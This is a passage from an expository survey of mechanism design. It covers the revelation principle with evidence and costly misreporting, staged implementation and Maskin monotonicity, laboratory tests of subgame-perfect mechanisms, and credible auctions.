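Allowing a second message can also make new functions possible. *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2001) considers three outcomes that all types rank the same way. The organiser wants to give type 1 the worst, type 2 the best and type 3 the middle one. With one message each, the three types would have to send three different messages. Type 3 can only send 3, so type 2 would have to send 2, but type 1 can also send 2 and would do so to get the best outcome. With two messages, the organiser can give the best outcome for 2 and 3 together,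 the middle one for 3 alone, and the worst for anything else.

In general, the organiser can ask an agent to state her type and then send every message she is able to send. Deneckere and Severinov prove that every implementable function can be implemented this way, provided that sending one message does not make another harder to send and that the organiser can impose an outcome bad enough to deter incomplete reports. An agent can then imitate another type only if she can send everything that type can. If M(θ) is the set of messages open to type θ, the test for f is

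u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) for every θ′ such that M(θ′) is contained in M(θ).

For Green and Laffont's three types, this leaves one inequality, which requires that type 2 not prefer type 3's outcome to her own. If no type can send every message that another type can, no inequalities remain and the organiser can implement any function.

This approach can reward people for being able to lie. Deneckere and Severinov study a seller some of whose customers always tell the truth while others lie freely. Suppose each unit costs the seller 4. High-value buyers would pay up to 10 for one unit or 15 for two, and low-value buyers would pay up to 6 or 9. The seller asks buyers which kind they are, and offers two units for 15 to those who say "high" and one unit for 6 to those who say "low". High-value buyers who can lie say "low" and gain 4, leaving the seller a profit of 2 on each of them.

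The seller can improve on this by also offering two units for 11 to anyone who says "low". High-value liars still gain 4, but the seller now makes a profit of 3 from them. Honest high-value buyers pay 15 for the same two units, and low-value buyers ignore the new offer. Deneckere and Severinov call this a "password" mechanism, because the answer gives access to a menu.

### Documents instead of messages

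Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, describe the same problem in terms of documents and other objects that people can show or withhold. They call evidence *normal* if every type has some *maximal evidence*, meaning evidence that another type can present only if it can also present everything the first type can.

In Green and Laffont's example, type 2 can send message 2 or message 3. If it can send only one at a time, it has no maximal evidence, because type 1 can also send 2 but not 3, and type 3 can also send 3 but not 2. If type 2 can send both together, the pair is maximal. More generally, evidence is normal whenever people can present any combination of the documents they hold, so Bull and Watson expect normality to hold in many real settings.

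When evidence is normal, the organiser can restrict attention to mechanisms in which agents honestly report their types and present their maximal evidence. Otherwise, which evidence an agent should present may depend on the social choice function. Suppose Ann has only document Q if her type is X, both Q and R if it is Y, and only R if it is Z, but she can present only one document. To reward types X and Y but not Z, the organiser must ask type Y for Q, because type Z could also present R. To reward Y and Z but not X, the organiser must ask type Y for R, because type X could also present Q.

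### When the evidence has to come second

Bull and Watson also found that the order of moves can matter when evidence is not normal. Suppose Ann and Ben both know whether the state is X, Y or Z. Ben has only document Q in state X, only document R in state Z, and both in state Y. He can again present only one. The organiser wants Ben to pay Ann a dollar in states X and Z but nothing in state Y.

No simultaneous mechanism can do this. Suppose that in state Y, Ben is supposed to report Y and present Q. If Ann falsely reports X, the organiser receives "X" from her and "Y" with document Q from him. But the organiser would receive the same if the state were X and Ben were lying. Deterring Ann's lie requires that Ben pay nothing, while deterring Ben's lie requires that he pay. If he is supposed to present R instead, the same problem arises when Ann reports Z.

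A sequential protocol solves it:

1. Ann names the state.
2. Ben hears her answer and presents a document.
3. Ben pays a dollar unless Ann named Y or his document proves her wrong.

When the state is Y, Ben can refute either lie Ann might tell. If she claims X, he presents R, which he could not have in state X. If she claims Z, he presents Q, which he could not have in state Z. She therefore gains nothing by lying, and when the state is X or Z, Ben has no document that refutes an honest answer. He needs to hear her claim before he chooses a document because neither one refutes both lies.

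This protocol achieves something in ordinary Nash equilibrium that no simultaneous mechanism can. The proof that a plan for a whole game tree can be treated as a single action assumes that every type can follow every plan. Bull and Watson prove that simultaneous mechanisms are enough if evidence is normal. If it is not, three stages are enough as long as each agent presents evidence only once. Agents privately report their types, the organiser privately replies to each of them, and the agents then present their evidence simultaneously. Bull and Watson compare this to a trial, in which the parties first make their claims and then support them.

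Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, likewise find that simultaneous mechanisms are insufficient when agents cannot send every combination of their messages. If the organiser has no outcome that punishes an agent, protocols in which agents reveal their evidence gradually can implement more social choice functions than simultaneous mechanisms. Deneckere and Severinov see this result as a foundation for a theory of debate.

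Strausz proposes keeping the revelation principle in its usual form by counting the evidence an agent must show as part of the outcome. In Green and Laffont's example, Ann first claims to be one of the three types, and she can claim any of them whatever her true type. If she claims to be type 2, she gets y on condition that she then sends message 3. Type 1 can make this claim but cannot send message 3, so all three types claim honestly.

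Kephart considers this of little use for finding a mechanism, because the organiser still has to work out which evidence to demand from each type, which is the computationally hard part. Strausz also acknowledges that forcing agents to present evidence may be too coercive for some settings, since many legal systems recognise a right to remain silent.

### Lies that cost money

Often a lie is possible but expensive. In Kephart's example, Ann offers Ben a crate of produce, which may be fresh, decent or rotten. Selling it is worth 20 to her in every case. Ben wants to accept fresh and decent produce and reject rotten produce, but he can judge a crate only by its appearance, which Ann can improve with dyes and scents:

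| True quality | Cost of looking fresh | Cost of looking decent | Cost of looking rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

If Ben accepts every crate that does not look rotten, Ann will spend 10 to make rotten produce look decent, sell it for 20, and gain 10. He should accept only crates that look fresh. Ann will then spend 10 to make decent produce look fresh, but she will not spend 30 to make rotten produce look fresh, because it would sell for only 20. This implements the function Ben wants, but only because Ann disguises decent produce. As in Green and Laffont's example, no mechanism with honest appearances implements it.

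This assumes that Ben cannot adjust the payments. If he can, he could also accept crates that look decent but charge Ann a fee of 10 for them. With decent produce, she pays Ben the 10 she would otherwise have spent on dye and is as well off as before. With rotten produce, she would spend 10 on dye and 10 on the fee to gain 20, so she has no reason to lie.

Payments do not always restore honesty. Suppose selling the crate is worth 35 to Ann if the produce is rotten and 20 otherwise. To get her to admit that the produce is rotten, Ben would have to pay her at least 25 more than she would get with a decent-looking crate. But then she would also make decent produce look rotten, since selling it is worth only 20 to her. The rule of accepting only crates that look fresh still works if Ben pays 8 for each crate he rejects. With rotten produce, she gets 8 by being honest and 5 by making it look fresh.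 With decent produce, she gets 10 by making it look fresh and 8 if it is rejected.

Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in a journal article with the same title as the thesis, determine when the principle holds for a given set of lying costs, whatever the outcomes and preferences. Let k(a, b) be the cost to type a of reporting b, with honest reports free. The answer depends on whether the honest mechanism must also preserve the payments or the agent's welfare in the original one. The conditions apply to all types a, b and c, with a and b different:

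| What must stay the same besides the outcomes | When the principle holds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | k(a, c) ≤ k(a, b) + k(b, c), or no chain of possible misreports leads from b back to a |
| The agent's welfare | k(a, c) ≤ k(a, b) + k(b, c) |
| The payments | If b can report c at any finite cost, k(a, c) ≤ k(a, b) |
| Both | Every lie is either free or impossible, and the nested range condition holds |

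The inequality in the second row means that lying in two steps never costs less than lying directly. Suppose type b used to pay k(b, c) to pass for c. The organiser can instead let b report honestly and charge her k(b, c). Type a could now imitate b at a total cost of k(a, b) + k(b, c). If this is at least k(a, c), the cost of imitating c directly, a has no new reason to lie. The crate example fails this test because making rotten produce look fresh costs 30 directly but only 20 in two steps.

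If every lie is free or impossible, the third row reduces to the nested range condition, so Green and Laffont's result is a special case.

These results assume that the agent sends one signal. Deneckere and Severinov instead consider agents who incur a separate cost for each false statement. If there are finitely many types and every lie has a cost, the organiser can ask for the same information repeatedly until lying is too costly for anyone. Honest agents incur no cost, so the organiser can implement any function. This could work with statements that are stressful or risky to falsify, but not with a crate that Ann needs to dye only once.

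### Actions that nobody else can take

An organiser can enter a bid for Ann but cannot exert effort for her. In Myerson's version of the principle, a mediator hears the agents' reports and recommends actions, and Ann still chooses her own effort. Myerson showed in a 1982 paper that whatever the agents can achieve in equilibrium with some other system of communication, they can also achieve in an equilibrium where everyone reports honestly and follows the recommendations.

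The proof is similar to the original one. The mediator works out what Ann would have said and done under her old strategy, sends her messages for her and recommends the action. If she lies about her type and then ignores the recommendation, she gets what she could have got in the old mechanism by sending another type's messages and then acting as she pleased. Recommendations must be private so that Ann does not learn more about the others than she did in the old mechanism.

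Let U(r, δ | θ) be the expected welfare of an agent of type θ who reports r and then responds to recommendations according to a rule δ. Honesty and obedience form an equilibrium if, for every agent,

U(θ, obey | θ) ≥ U(r, δ | θ) for every type θ, report r and rule δ.

Ruling out lying and disobedience separately is not enough. Suppose the organiser hires Ann for a repair. Careful work costs her 2 if she is quick and 6 if she is slow, and it succeeds 90% of the time. Careless work costs her nothing and succeeds half the time. The organiser sees only whether the repair succeeds, and wants Ann to be careful only if she is quick. If she reports that she is quick, the organiser recommends careful work and pays her 6 if the repair succeeds. If she reports that she is slow, the organiser recommends careless work and pays her 1 whether or not the repair succeeds.

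| Ann's behaviour | Expected gain if quick | Expected gain if slow |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and obedient | 3.4 | 1 |
| Honest, then disobedient | 3 | −5 |
| Lies, then obeys | 1 | −0.6 |
| Lies, then disobeys | −1 | 3 |

If Ann is slow, she gains by claiming to be quick and then working carelessly, though she would not gain by lying and then working carefully, or by being honest and then disobeying. The organiser can prevent this by raising the fixed payment from 1 to 3.2. A slow worker then prefers 3.2 to 3, and a quick one still prefers 3.4 to 3.2.

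Evidence and costly lies both fit this framework. Bull and Watson describe one of their results as a version of Myerson's, and *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) extends the connection to evidence and misreporting with any structure of costs. In the produce example, Ann can honestly tell Ben that her produce is decent, and he can recommend that she make it look fresh. If it is rotten and she claims it is decent, he makes the same recommendation, but following it would cost her 30. *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling* (2023) notes another combined deviation, in which an agent lies, sees which costly signal the organiser recommends and then decides whether to walk away.

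### Several stages

Myerson extended the result in 1986 to agents who learn and act over several stages. At each stage, agents confidentially report what they have just learned, and the mediator recommends only what to do next, because if Ann heard her later recommendations early, she might infer something about the others and find a new profitable deviation. She must also have no reason to lie at one stage in order to disobey at a later one.

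The revelation principle holds for Nash equilibrium, but Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed in 2021 that it can fail under the stricter standard of sequential equilibrium. Some outcomes then need messages other than reports and recommended actions. The principle still holds when there is only one agent, or when agents have either private information or hidden actions, but not both. It also holds in general for a somewhat weaker form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

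Sugaya and Wolitzky also found a way to use honest and obedient mechanisms when the principle fails. An outcome is possible in sequential equilibrium exactly when it is possible in an honest and obedient Nash equilibrium that never calls for a *codominated* action. Myerson had introduced codominated actions to generalise dominated actions to games with several stages.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a multi-period version of the revelation principle in which the reports an agent can make depend on her type. The proof requires that an agent who can report another type can also send the messages that type would have sent in the original mechanism. The same requirement made the nested range condition work.

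### Wu's objection

Haoyang Wu claims that Myerson's version fails whenever strategies are physical actions. Wu (2020), in *The revelation principle fails*, contrasts a plan for a chess game, which a player can send as a message, with a tennis match, which somebody has to play. The argument is as follows:

1. Ann reports a false type, and the organiser recommends the action that suits it.
2. She ignores the recommendation and takes the action that suits her true type.
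3. The organiser observes everyone's actions and applies an outcome rule that depends only on those actions, so Ann gets the same outcome as if she had been honest and obedient.
4. The false report has protected her privacy, so she strictly prefers to lie.

The first three steps are correct for a mechanism whose outcome depends only on actions, but the fourth does not follow. In Wu's model, an agent's welfare depends only on the outcome and her type, so Ann is equally well off either way. Wu's definition of equilibrium requires only that no other strategy does better, so honesty and obedience form an equilibrium. Lying and disobeying is another equilibrium with the same outcome, but its existence does not contradict the revelation principle. Wu gets a strict preference for lying by placing a value on privacy that is not included in the agents' stated utilities.

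If agents do value privacy, their utilities should include it, and an honest report then has a cost. The principle can fail in that case, but not because of physical actions. Suppose a seller offers Ann a painting for 50. In the direct mechanism, she reports what it is worth to her and buys it at 50 if her report is higher. If it is worth 60 to her, she gets the same result by reporting 70, so concern for privacy would lead her to lie. This example involves only messages, and Wu accepts that the principle holds for messages. When strategies are actions, a false report does not always protect privacy either, because the organiser can infer Ann's type from what she does if each type acts differently.

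Wu had raised a different objection in *A note on revelation principle from an energy perspective* (2010). An organiser who takes over the agents' physical actions needs enough energy and skill to perform them all. This limits the ordinary direct mechanism but not Myerson's version, in which the agents still do the work and the mediator only advises them.

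## When agents know one another's preferences

Ann owns a painting that Ben wants to buy. Both can see whether it is good or poor, but neither could prove it in court. They want Ben to pay what the painting is worth to him, which is 14 if it is good and 10 if it is poor. A court cannot enforce that agreement directly, but it can enforce a contract that bases the price on what Ann and Ben say. Only the organiser who drafts the contract does not know the *state*, meaning everyone's preferences.

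### Unanimous lies

Suppose three or more agents each name the state at the same time, and the organiser ignores a single dissenter. Nobody can change the outcome alone, so everyone naming the true state is an equilibrium. But Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, point out that this kind of mechanism also has many untruthful equilibria. If everyone names the same false state, no one can change that outcome alone either.

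With two agents, the organiser can threaten that if their reports differ, both will get an outcome they dislike. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, show that it is then an equilibrium for both agents to report the same state, even if that state is not the true one. The honesty inequalities are so easy to satisfy here that the revelation principle rules out almost no social choice functions.

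Agents might settle on the truth because it stands out. Moore and Repullo doubt this, because a false equilibrium may suit the agents better. For example, employees who would all rather work less hard could coordinate on misleading their manager. An organiser can ignore such equilibria only if she shares the optimism that Whitmeyer described. Otherwise she needs full implementation, in which every equilibrium gives the prescribed outcome.

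### Maskin monotonicity

In 1977, Eric Maskin worked out which social choice functions a one-shot mechanism can fully implement when agents know the state. He assumed that agents play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each agent's plan is best for that agent given the others' plans.

Suppose the function f prescribes outcome a in state θ. Now compare another state θ′ in which a has not fallen in anyone's ranking. That is, for every agent i and every outcome b,

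u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ) implies u_i(a, θ′) ≥ u_i(b, θ′).

*Maskin monotonicity* requires f to prescribe a in θ′ too. The proof that this is necessary is short:

1. If a mechanism implements f, some equilibrium in state θ leads to a. Any outcome an agent could reach by changing her plan is no better for her than a.
2. In state θ′, those outcomes are still no better for her than a, so the same plans are an equilibrium there.
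3. The mechanism therefore has an equilibrium leading to a in θ′. If f prescribes something else, that equilibrium is a bad one.

With three or more agents, monotonicity is also sufficient if the function satisfies *no veto power*, meaning that it adopts any outcome that all agents but one rank highest. No veto power holds automatically when agents always want more of some private good such as money, because each agent wants all of it and so no two agents rank the same outcome highest.

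The rule for the painting is not monotonic. If the painting is poor, the rule prescribes a sale at 10. If it is good, Ann's preferences are the same, since she cares only about money, and a sale at 10 does not fall relative to any alternative in Ben's ranking. Monotonicity would therefore require a sale at 10 for a good painting too.

Moore and Repullo give the example of a bridge that every household values at 1. If one household's value rises to 100, monotonicity does not allow the organiser to charge that household more. In voting, Maskin and Sjostrom report that a monotonic rule with a single winner must be dictatorial if there are three or more options, each option wins in some state, and voters can rank the options in any strict order.

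### Announcing, challenging and testing

Moore and Repullo found that taking turns can get around this limit. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate the method with an example by Oliver Hart and John Moore, which works as follows for the painting:

1. Ben announces "good" or "poor". If he says "good", he buys the painting for 14 and the game ends.
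2. If he says "poor", Ann can accept this or challenge it. If she accepts, he buys the painting for 10 and the game ends.
3. If she challenges, Ben pays a fine of 9 to a third party, who then offers him the painting for 6.
   - If he buys it, Ann receives both the 6 and his fine.
   - If he refuses, Ann also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the painting.

The offer at step 3 is a test of Ben's announcement. He has already paid the fine, so it does not affect his choice. Refusing gives him a half-chance of the painting, worth 7 if it is good and 5 if it is poor. Buying gives him 8 or 4. He therefore buys only if the painting is good. Working backwards from there gives everyone's best choice:

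| Decision | Painting is good | Painting is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, offered it for 6 | Buys (8 rather than 7) | Refuses (5 rather than 4) |
| Ann, after hearing "poor" | Challenges (15 rather than 10) | Accepts (10 rather than −9) |
| Ben, at the start | Says "good" (0 rather than −1) | Says "poor" (0 rather than −4) |

(Aghion and colleagues put Ann's result from a false challenge at −4, because they count her half-chance of keeping the painting as worth 5 to her. The comparison comes out the same way.)

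These choices form the only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a profile of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Ben tells the truth, Ann never challenges and nobody pays a fine.

The game still has a bad Nash equilibrium. Ben could say that a good painting is poor and plan to refuse any offer at step 3. Ann would then lose 9 by challenging, so she accepts. If both had to submit complete plans simultaneously, neither would have a reason to change theirs. But when they act in turn, Ben would not carry out his threat, because if Ann did challenge, he would gain 1 by buying.

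Xiong showed that sequential protocols often achieve no more than simultaneous ones for partial implementation, but they can achieve much more for full implementation. Moore and Repullo prove that if there is a private good such as money and at least three agents, some staged mechanism implements any social choice function. The same can hold with two agents if the organiser can waste enough of the private good, as happens with the fines here. Three stages are enough, though some of the general mechanisms require simultaneous moves and are much more complicated than this one.

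For each possible lie, the organiser needs two outcomes that an honest agent and a liar would rank in opposite orders. The organiser tests a challenged agent by letting them choose between the two. No such pair exists when only the intensity of people's preferences changes and their rankings stay the same, so the method cannot implement a rule that depends on such changes.

The agents must also be unable to undo a wasteful result by renegotiating. Suppose Ben refuses a good painting at step 3 and Ann wins the coin toss. She has no use for the painting, so they might agree on a sale at 7. If Ben expects this, refusing is worth 7 + ½ × 7 = 10.5 to him, more than the 8 he gets by buying. He would then refuse the painting whatever its quality, and Ann would no longer dare to challenge him. Maskin and Sjostrom conclude that renegotiation can make the problem much harder with two agents, but that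 the general results still seem to hold in economic settings with three or more.

### A little doubt about the state

The argument also assumes that Ann and Ben are certain of the painting's quality, and certain that the other is too. Aghion and colleagues show that even slight doubt can eliminate the honest equilibrium.

Suppose good and poor paintings are equally common, and Ann and Ben each form a private impression of this one. Ann's impression is wrong about once in 100 times, and Ben's once in 10,000. Suppose also that Ben always reports his impression honestly.

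1. Ann thinks the painting is good, but Ben says it is poor. One of them must be wrong, and it is much more likely to be her. She is now 99.5% sure that the painting is poor.
2. She expects Ben to refuse the offer if she challenges him, so she accepts his announcement.
3. Ben foresees this. When he thinks the painting is good, he can say "poor" and get it for 10. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium.

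When Ann was certain of the quality, nothing Ben said could change her mind. Now his announcement, if honest, is better evidence than her own observation, which makes it profitable for him to lie.

Letting the agents randomise does not restore honesty. If Ann nearly always challenged what looked to her like a lie, Ben would strictly prefer to be honest, and she would then have no reason to challenge. Aghion and colleagues prove that, with doubts of this kind, no equilibria approach truth-telling as the doubts shrink to zero. They also find that, for any function that is not strategy-proof, some arbitrarily small doubts leave the same type of mechanism with no equilibrium without randomisation in which the agents report their own preferences honestly. These results do not rule out equilibria in which agents sometimes lie but the outcome is usually close to the right one.

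Other doubts can create a bad equilibrium. Suppose that when Ann's and Ben's impressions differ, the one who thinks the painting is poor is almost certainly right. Then there is an equilibrium in which Ben always says "poor", Ann never challenges him, and Ben would refuse the offer if she did.

His refusal was an empty threat when both agents were certain, but now it can be credible, because a challenge would surprise him and he would have to decide what it means. He may conclude that Ann thinks the painting is poor and challenged him by mistake. If the doubts are on the order of 1%, he is then about 99% sure the painting is poor, even though it looked good to him, and he prefers the coin toss to paying 6. Ann therefore has no reason to challenge, and Ben gets good paintings for 10.

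Aghion and colleagues prove that every staged mechanism with finitely many actions has this weakness if it implements a function that is not Maskin monotonic. Maskin's proof shows that such a mechanism must have a bad Nash equilibrium in some state. The stages rule out this equilibrium by making a threat it relies on empty, but a suitable small doubt makes the threat credible again. If a function satisfies a slightly stronger form of monotonicity, one-shot mechanisms can in many settings implement it even when agents have small doubts.

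How serious this is depends on which doubts are realistic. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, accepts that monotonicity is very restrictive. Firms violate it, for example, when they pay more to workers who have better offers elsewhere. But the paper argues that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and it considers only doubts consistent with this. That seems to exclude the second set of doubts above, where Ben lets Ann's opinion of what the painting is worth to him overrule his own, but it does not exclude the first, where Ben is better informed than Ann.

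### Buyers who punish a justified challenge

*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) tested a mechanism of this type in the laboratory. A seller first chooses how much effort to put into a product. High effort costs her 120 and makes the product worth 260 to the buyer, while low effort costs her 30 and makes it worth 120. The buyer and seller both see this value, but the price can depend only on the value v that the buyer announces, from 100 to 300 in steps of 20. The price is 70 + 0.75 × (v − 100).

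If the buyer is honest, the seller gains 70 from high effort and 55 from low effort, so she should choose high effort. If she cannot challenge him, he will announce 100 and pay 70, and high effort would cost her 50 more than she receives.

If the seller challenges the buyer, he pays a fine of 250 and can buy the product for 5 more than the value he announced. If he buys it, she receives the price and his fine. If he refuses, there is no trade and she also pays a fine of 250. In theory, buyers should always tell the truth.

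In experiments, buyers and sellers often did not behave as subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts. The online appendix to Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) reports that sellers chose high effort in only 57% of 460 rounds, and that buyers then slightly understated the value in 54% of cases. When the value was 260 and the buyer announced 240, sellers challenged only 18% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), reports that buyers rejected about 80% of the offers that followed a challenge.

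A challenged buyer can retaliate cheaply by rejecting the offer. If he announced 240, he can buy the product for 245 and gain 15. If he refuses, he gives up that 15 but leaves the seller with −250 instead of 495, a difference of 745. A buyer willing to give up slightly more than two cents to cost the seller a dollar will refuse. Retaliation is more expensive for a seller who expects a refusal. By challenging, she would lose 425 to make the buyer lose 335, or about $1.27 for each dollar he loses.

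The subjects' beliefs fit this explanation. After high effort, 82% of buyers thought sellers would be unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240 or would never challenge it. Among sellers who had chosen high effort and then heard a small lie, 72% thought the buyer would be unlikely to accept the offer or would never accept it. Random mistakes are a less plausible explanation, because buyers would then also have accepted many offers they should have refused. Two weeks before the experiment, Fehr and colleagues had used a questionnaire to measure how inclined each subject was to return unkindness. Buyers who were strongly inclined to do so told significantly more small lies.

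Fehr and colleagues tried two changes that, in theory, should not have affected honesty. In one, they reduced every price by 20, which makes honesty more attractive if sellers challenge lies more often than true announcements. In the other, they also reduced the fines from 250 to 80.

| | Original | Lower prices | Lower prices and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 460 | 260 | 200 |
| High effort | 57% | 75% | 79% |
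| Small lies after high effort | 54% | 16% | 10% |
| Challenges when the value was 260 and the buyer announced 240 | 18% | 58% | 100% |
| Offers rejected after a challenge to a small lie | About 80% | 79% | 64% |
| Pairs that kept the mechanism when they could opt out | Under half | About 35% | 36% |

Each change reduced small lies but led to new distortions. With lower prices, 38% of buyers overstated the value after high effort, apparently because they feared that sellers would challenge even an honest announcement. When Fehr and colleagues prohibited such challenges in a further version, no buyer overstated the value after high effort.

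With lower fines, 41% of buyers announced the minimum of 100 after high effort. They expected a challenge and almost always accepted the offer that followed, which gave them 260 − 105 − 80 = 75 for certain. An honest buyer would gain 90 if the seller accepted his announcement but lose 80 if she challenged it and he refused the offer. Buyers who turned down a fair gamble in a separate test were much more likely to take the safe 75.

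### Mechanisms that expect retaliation and doubt

Fehr and colleagues then designed a mechanism that uses sellers' desire to retaliate. The buyer and the seller announce the value simultaneously. If their announcements differ, the seller pays her fine immediately and then decides whether to challenge. A challenge costs her less because she has already paid the fine. With the original prices and fines, she would give up 175 instead of 425 to make a lying buyer lose 335, or about 0.52 instead of 1.27 for each unit the buyer loses. In the experiment, the new mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling and high efficiency.

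The new mechanism does not solve the problem for every group. Fehr and colleagues show that for some levels of retaliatory feeling, the original mechanism has only honest equilibria, while the new one also has an equilibrium in which both sides announce the same false value. Simultaneous announcements can bring back the unanimous lies that the sequential stages were meant to prevent.

In these experiments, subjects knew the value for certain. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) compared this case with one in which buyers and sellers were slightly uncertain, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. Subjects often lied even under certainty. *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, an earlier version of the study, reports that lies increased significantly even when the uncertainty was only 1%. Sellers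 also began to challenge low announcements that were true, because they thought buyers might accept the offer anyway. Small doubts therefore change behaviour as well as equilibria, although the sellers' mistake here differs from the one in the theory, where sellers are too ready to believe what buyers announce.

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, developed a two-stage mechanism based on simultaneous reports. When agents know the state, it can fully implement any social choice function under *initial rationalizability*, which assumes that agents act rationally and start out expecting the same of one another, but does not restrict what they conclude after a surprise. Leaving those conclusions open is useful because the bad equilibrium for the painting depended on how Ben interpreted an unexpected challenge.

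Chen and colleagues also prove that their mechanism still works when agents have small doubts about the state. Since the negative theorem of Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues covers all finite staged mechanisms, the new guarantee presumably applies to a narrower class of doubts. In experiments, the mechanism performed well with and without uncertainty. Chen and colleagues report that it produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than various earlier proposals. They also report that subjects were willing to use it when given the choice, whereas most pairs in the experiments by Fehr and colleagues abandoned the original mechanism.

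### When agents know only their own types

Stages can also help with full implementation when agents have private information. A one-shot mechanism can fully implement a function only if the function satisfies *Bayesian monotonicity* as well as the honesty inequalities. Bayesian monotonicity requires that, for every set of lies that would change the outcome, some agent prefers an alternative to the outcome of the lies, and that none of her types would prefer this alternative if everyone were honest. The organiser can then offer her the alternative as a reward for objecting to the lies.

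Bergin and Sen's *Extensive Form Implementation in Incomplete Information Environments* shows that a staged mechanism can work under a weaker condition, because agents learn from earlier reports. Suppose Ann is equally likely to be type a or type b. A report of b means she is type b if she is honest, but type a if each type claims to be the other. In equilibrium, Ben knows which strategy she is using, so he can infer her true type from her report in either case. If his preferences depend on her type, the organiser can add a second stage in which Ben acts differently when her reports are false, and choose its outcomes so that the lies no longer form an equilibrium.

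Bergin and Sen call their condition *posterior reversal* and prove that it is sufficient for full implementation in stages, although the honesty inequalities remain necessary. The result covers only equilibria in which agents do not randomise. The condition requires honest and false reports to lead to different conclusions under every belief consistent with the agents' strategies, so the result does not depend on a particular theory of how agents interpret surprises.

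## When the organiser can depart from the protocol

In every protocol so far, the organiser has applied the announced rule, and only the agents could gain by misbehaving. The proof of the revelation principle depends on the organiser following the rule. Suppose Ann bids 10 and Ben bids 6 in a sealed second-price auction. Ann should win and pay 6. If the seller tells her that the other bid was 9, she pays 9 and the seller gains 3. Ann cannot detect the lie, because Ben could have bid 9. If she expects to pay nearly her own bid whenever she wins, she has a reason to bid less than the painting is worth to her.

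Vickrey observed that the first-price auction is "automatically self-policing" and that the second-price auction is not. Akbarpour and Li (2020) collect examples of cheating in *Credible Auctions*. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot. According to the trade press, some online advertising platforms raise their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Hiring a neutral third party may not help, because auction houses usually earn a commission on the sale price. A seller's reputation is also a weak safeguard when bidders cannot tell that the seller has cheated.

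### Deviations that no bidder can detect

Akbarpour and Li model an organiser who telephones the agents one at a time. In each call, the organiser tells the agent which information set she has reached, and the agent chooses one of the actions available there. The organiser can call agents in the wrong order, misreport what others have done or choose the wrong outcome, as long as no single agent could notice.

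Ann's *observation* consists of her own calls and whatever she sees of the outcome. In an auction, she sees whether she wins and what she pays. Let o₁(R, θ₁, θ₂) be her observation when the organiser follows the rules R, both bidders follow their strategies and their types are θ₁ and θ₂. Another way of running the protocol, R′, is a *safe deviation* if, for every θ₁ and θ₂, Ben has some possible type t₂ such that

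o₁(R′, θ₁, θ₂) = o₁(R, θ₁, t₂),

and the same holds for Ben's observation. The type t₂ is an innocent explanation for what Ann saw. In the example, it is a type of Ben that bids 9. A protocol is *credible* if the organiser expects to do at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation, given that the agents follow their strategies.

The organiser can begin a safe deviation before the final outcome. Suppose a broker is meant to pass on a seller's asking price of 100 to a buyer, in return for a 10% commission. The broker can instead quote 120 and keep the extra 20 if the buyer accepts.

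Ann and Ben could expose the false bid of 9 by comparing what they saw. Akbarpour and Li show that a credible protocol stays credible when groups of agents can share what they saw. But in a second-price auction, sharing only rules out false bids if every bidder takes part, because the seller can attribute an invented bid to anyone who keeps her bid private. Bidders often want this privacy, and sellers often forbid them to talk to prevent collusion.

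### Static, strategy-proof or credible

Akbarpour and Li's main results concern *optimal* auctions, which bring in the highest expected revenue possible when bidders play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium and are free to stay out. Such an auction usually has a *reserve price*, below which the seller keeps the item. The results assume that:

- the seller has one item, no use for it and an interest only in revenue;
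- bidders know their own values, which are independent draws from the same distribution;
- the distribution is *regular*, meaning that v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with v, where F(v) is the probability of a value below v and f is the density;
- only the winner pays.

An auction is *static* if each bidder acts once, without hearing anything about the others. Under these conditions, the first-price auction with the right reserve is the only optimal auction that is both static and credible, apart from differences that occur with probability zero.

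If the same bid from Ann could win at two different prices, depending on what Ben bids, the seller could always charge her the higher one. In a credible static auction, the winner's payment must therefore depend only on her own bid. An optimal auction must also sell to the bidder with the highest value, and together these requirements give the first-price auction. Conversely, the first-price auction is credible because the seller can only sell to a bidder at that bidder's own bid or not sell at all, so accepting the highest bid is best. If losers may pay too, other static auctions are also credible, including some in which everyone pays their own bid.

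The ascending auction with an optimal reserve is credible and strategy-proof. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, which makes the optimal reserve 5. If Ben quits at 6, the seller could pretend that Ben is still bidding, but the seller knows only that Ann's value is between 6 and 10. If Ann then quits at a higher price, the seller cannot go back and sell her the painting at 6.

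| Price at which the seller plans to stop | Chance that Ann is still in | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (following the rules) | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 3/4 | 5.25 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 4 |

In the sealed auction, the seller had already seen Ann's bid of 10 and could raise the price to 9 without risking the sale.

The general proof uses the fact that staying in up to one's value is obviously dominant in an ascending auction, so it remains a bidder's best strategy under any safe deviation. If some safe deviation raised expected revenue, the seller could announce it as the rule, and bidders would behave the same way. The resulting auction would raise more expected revenue than the optimal one, which is impossible.

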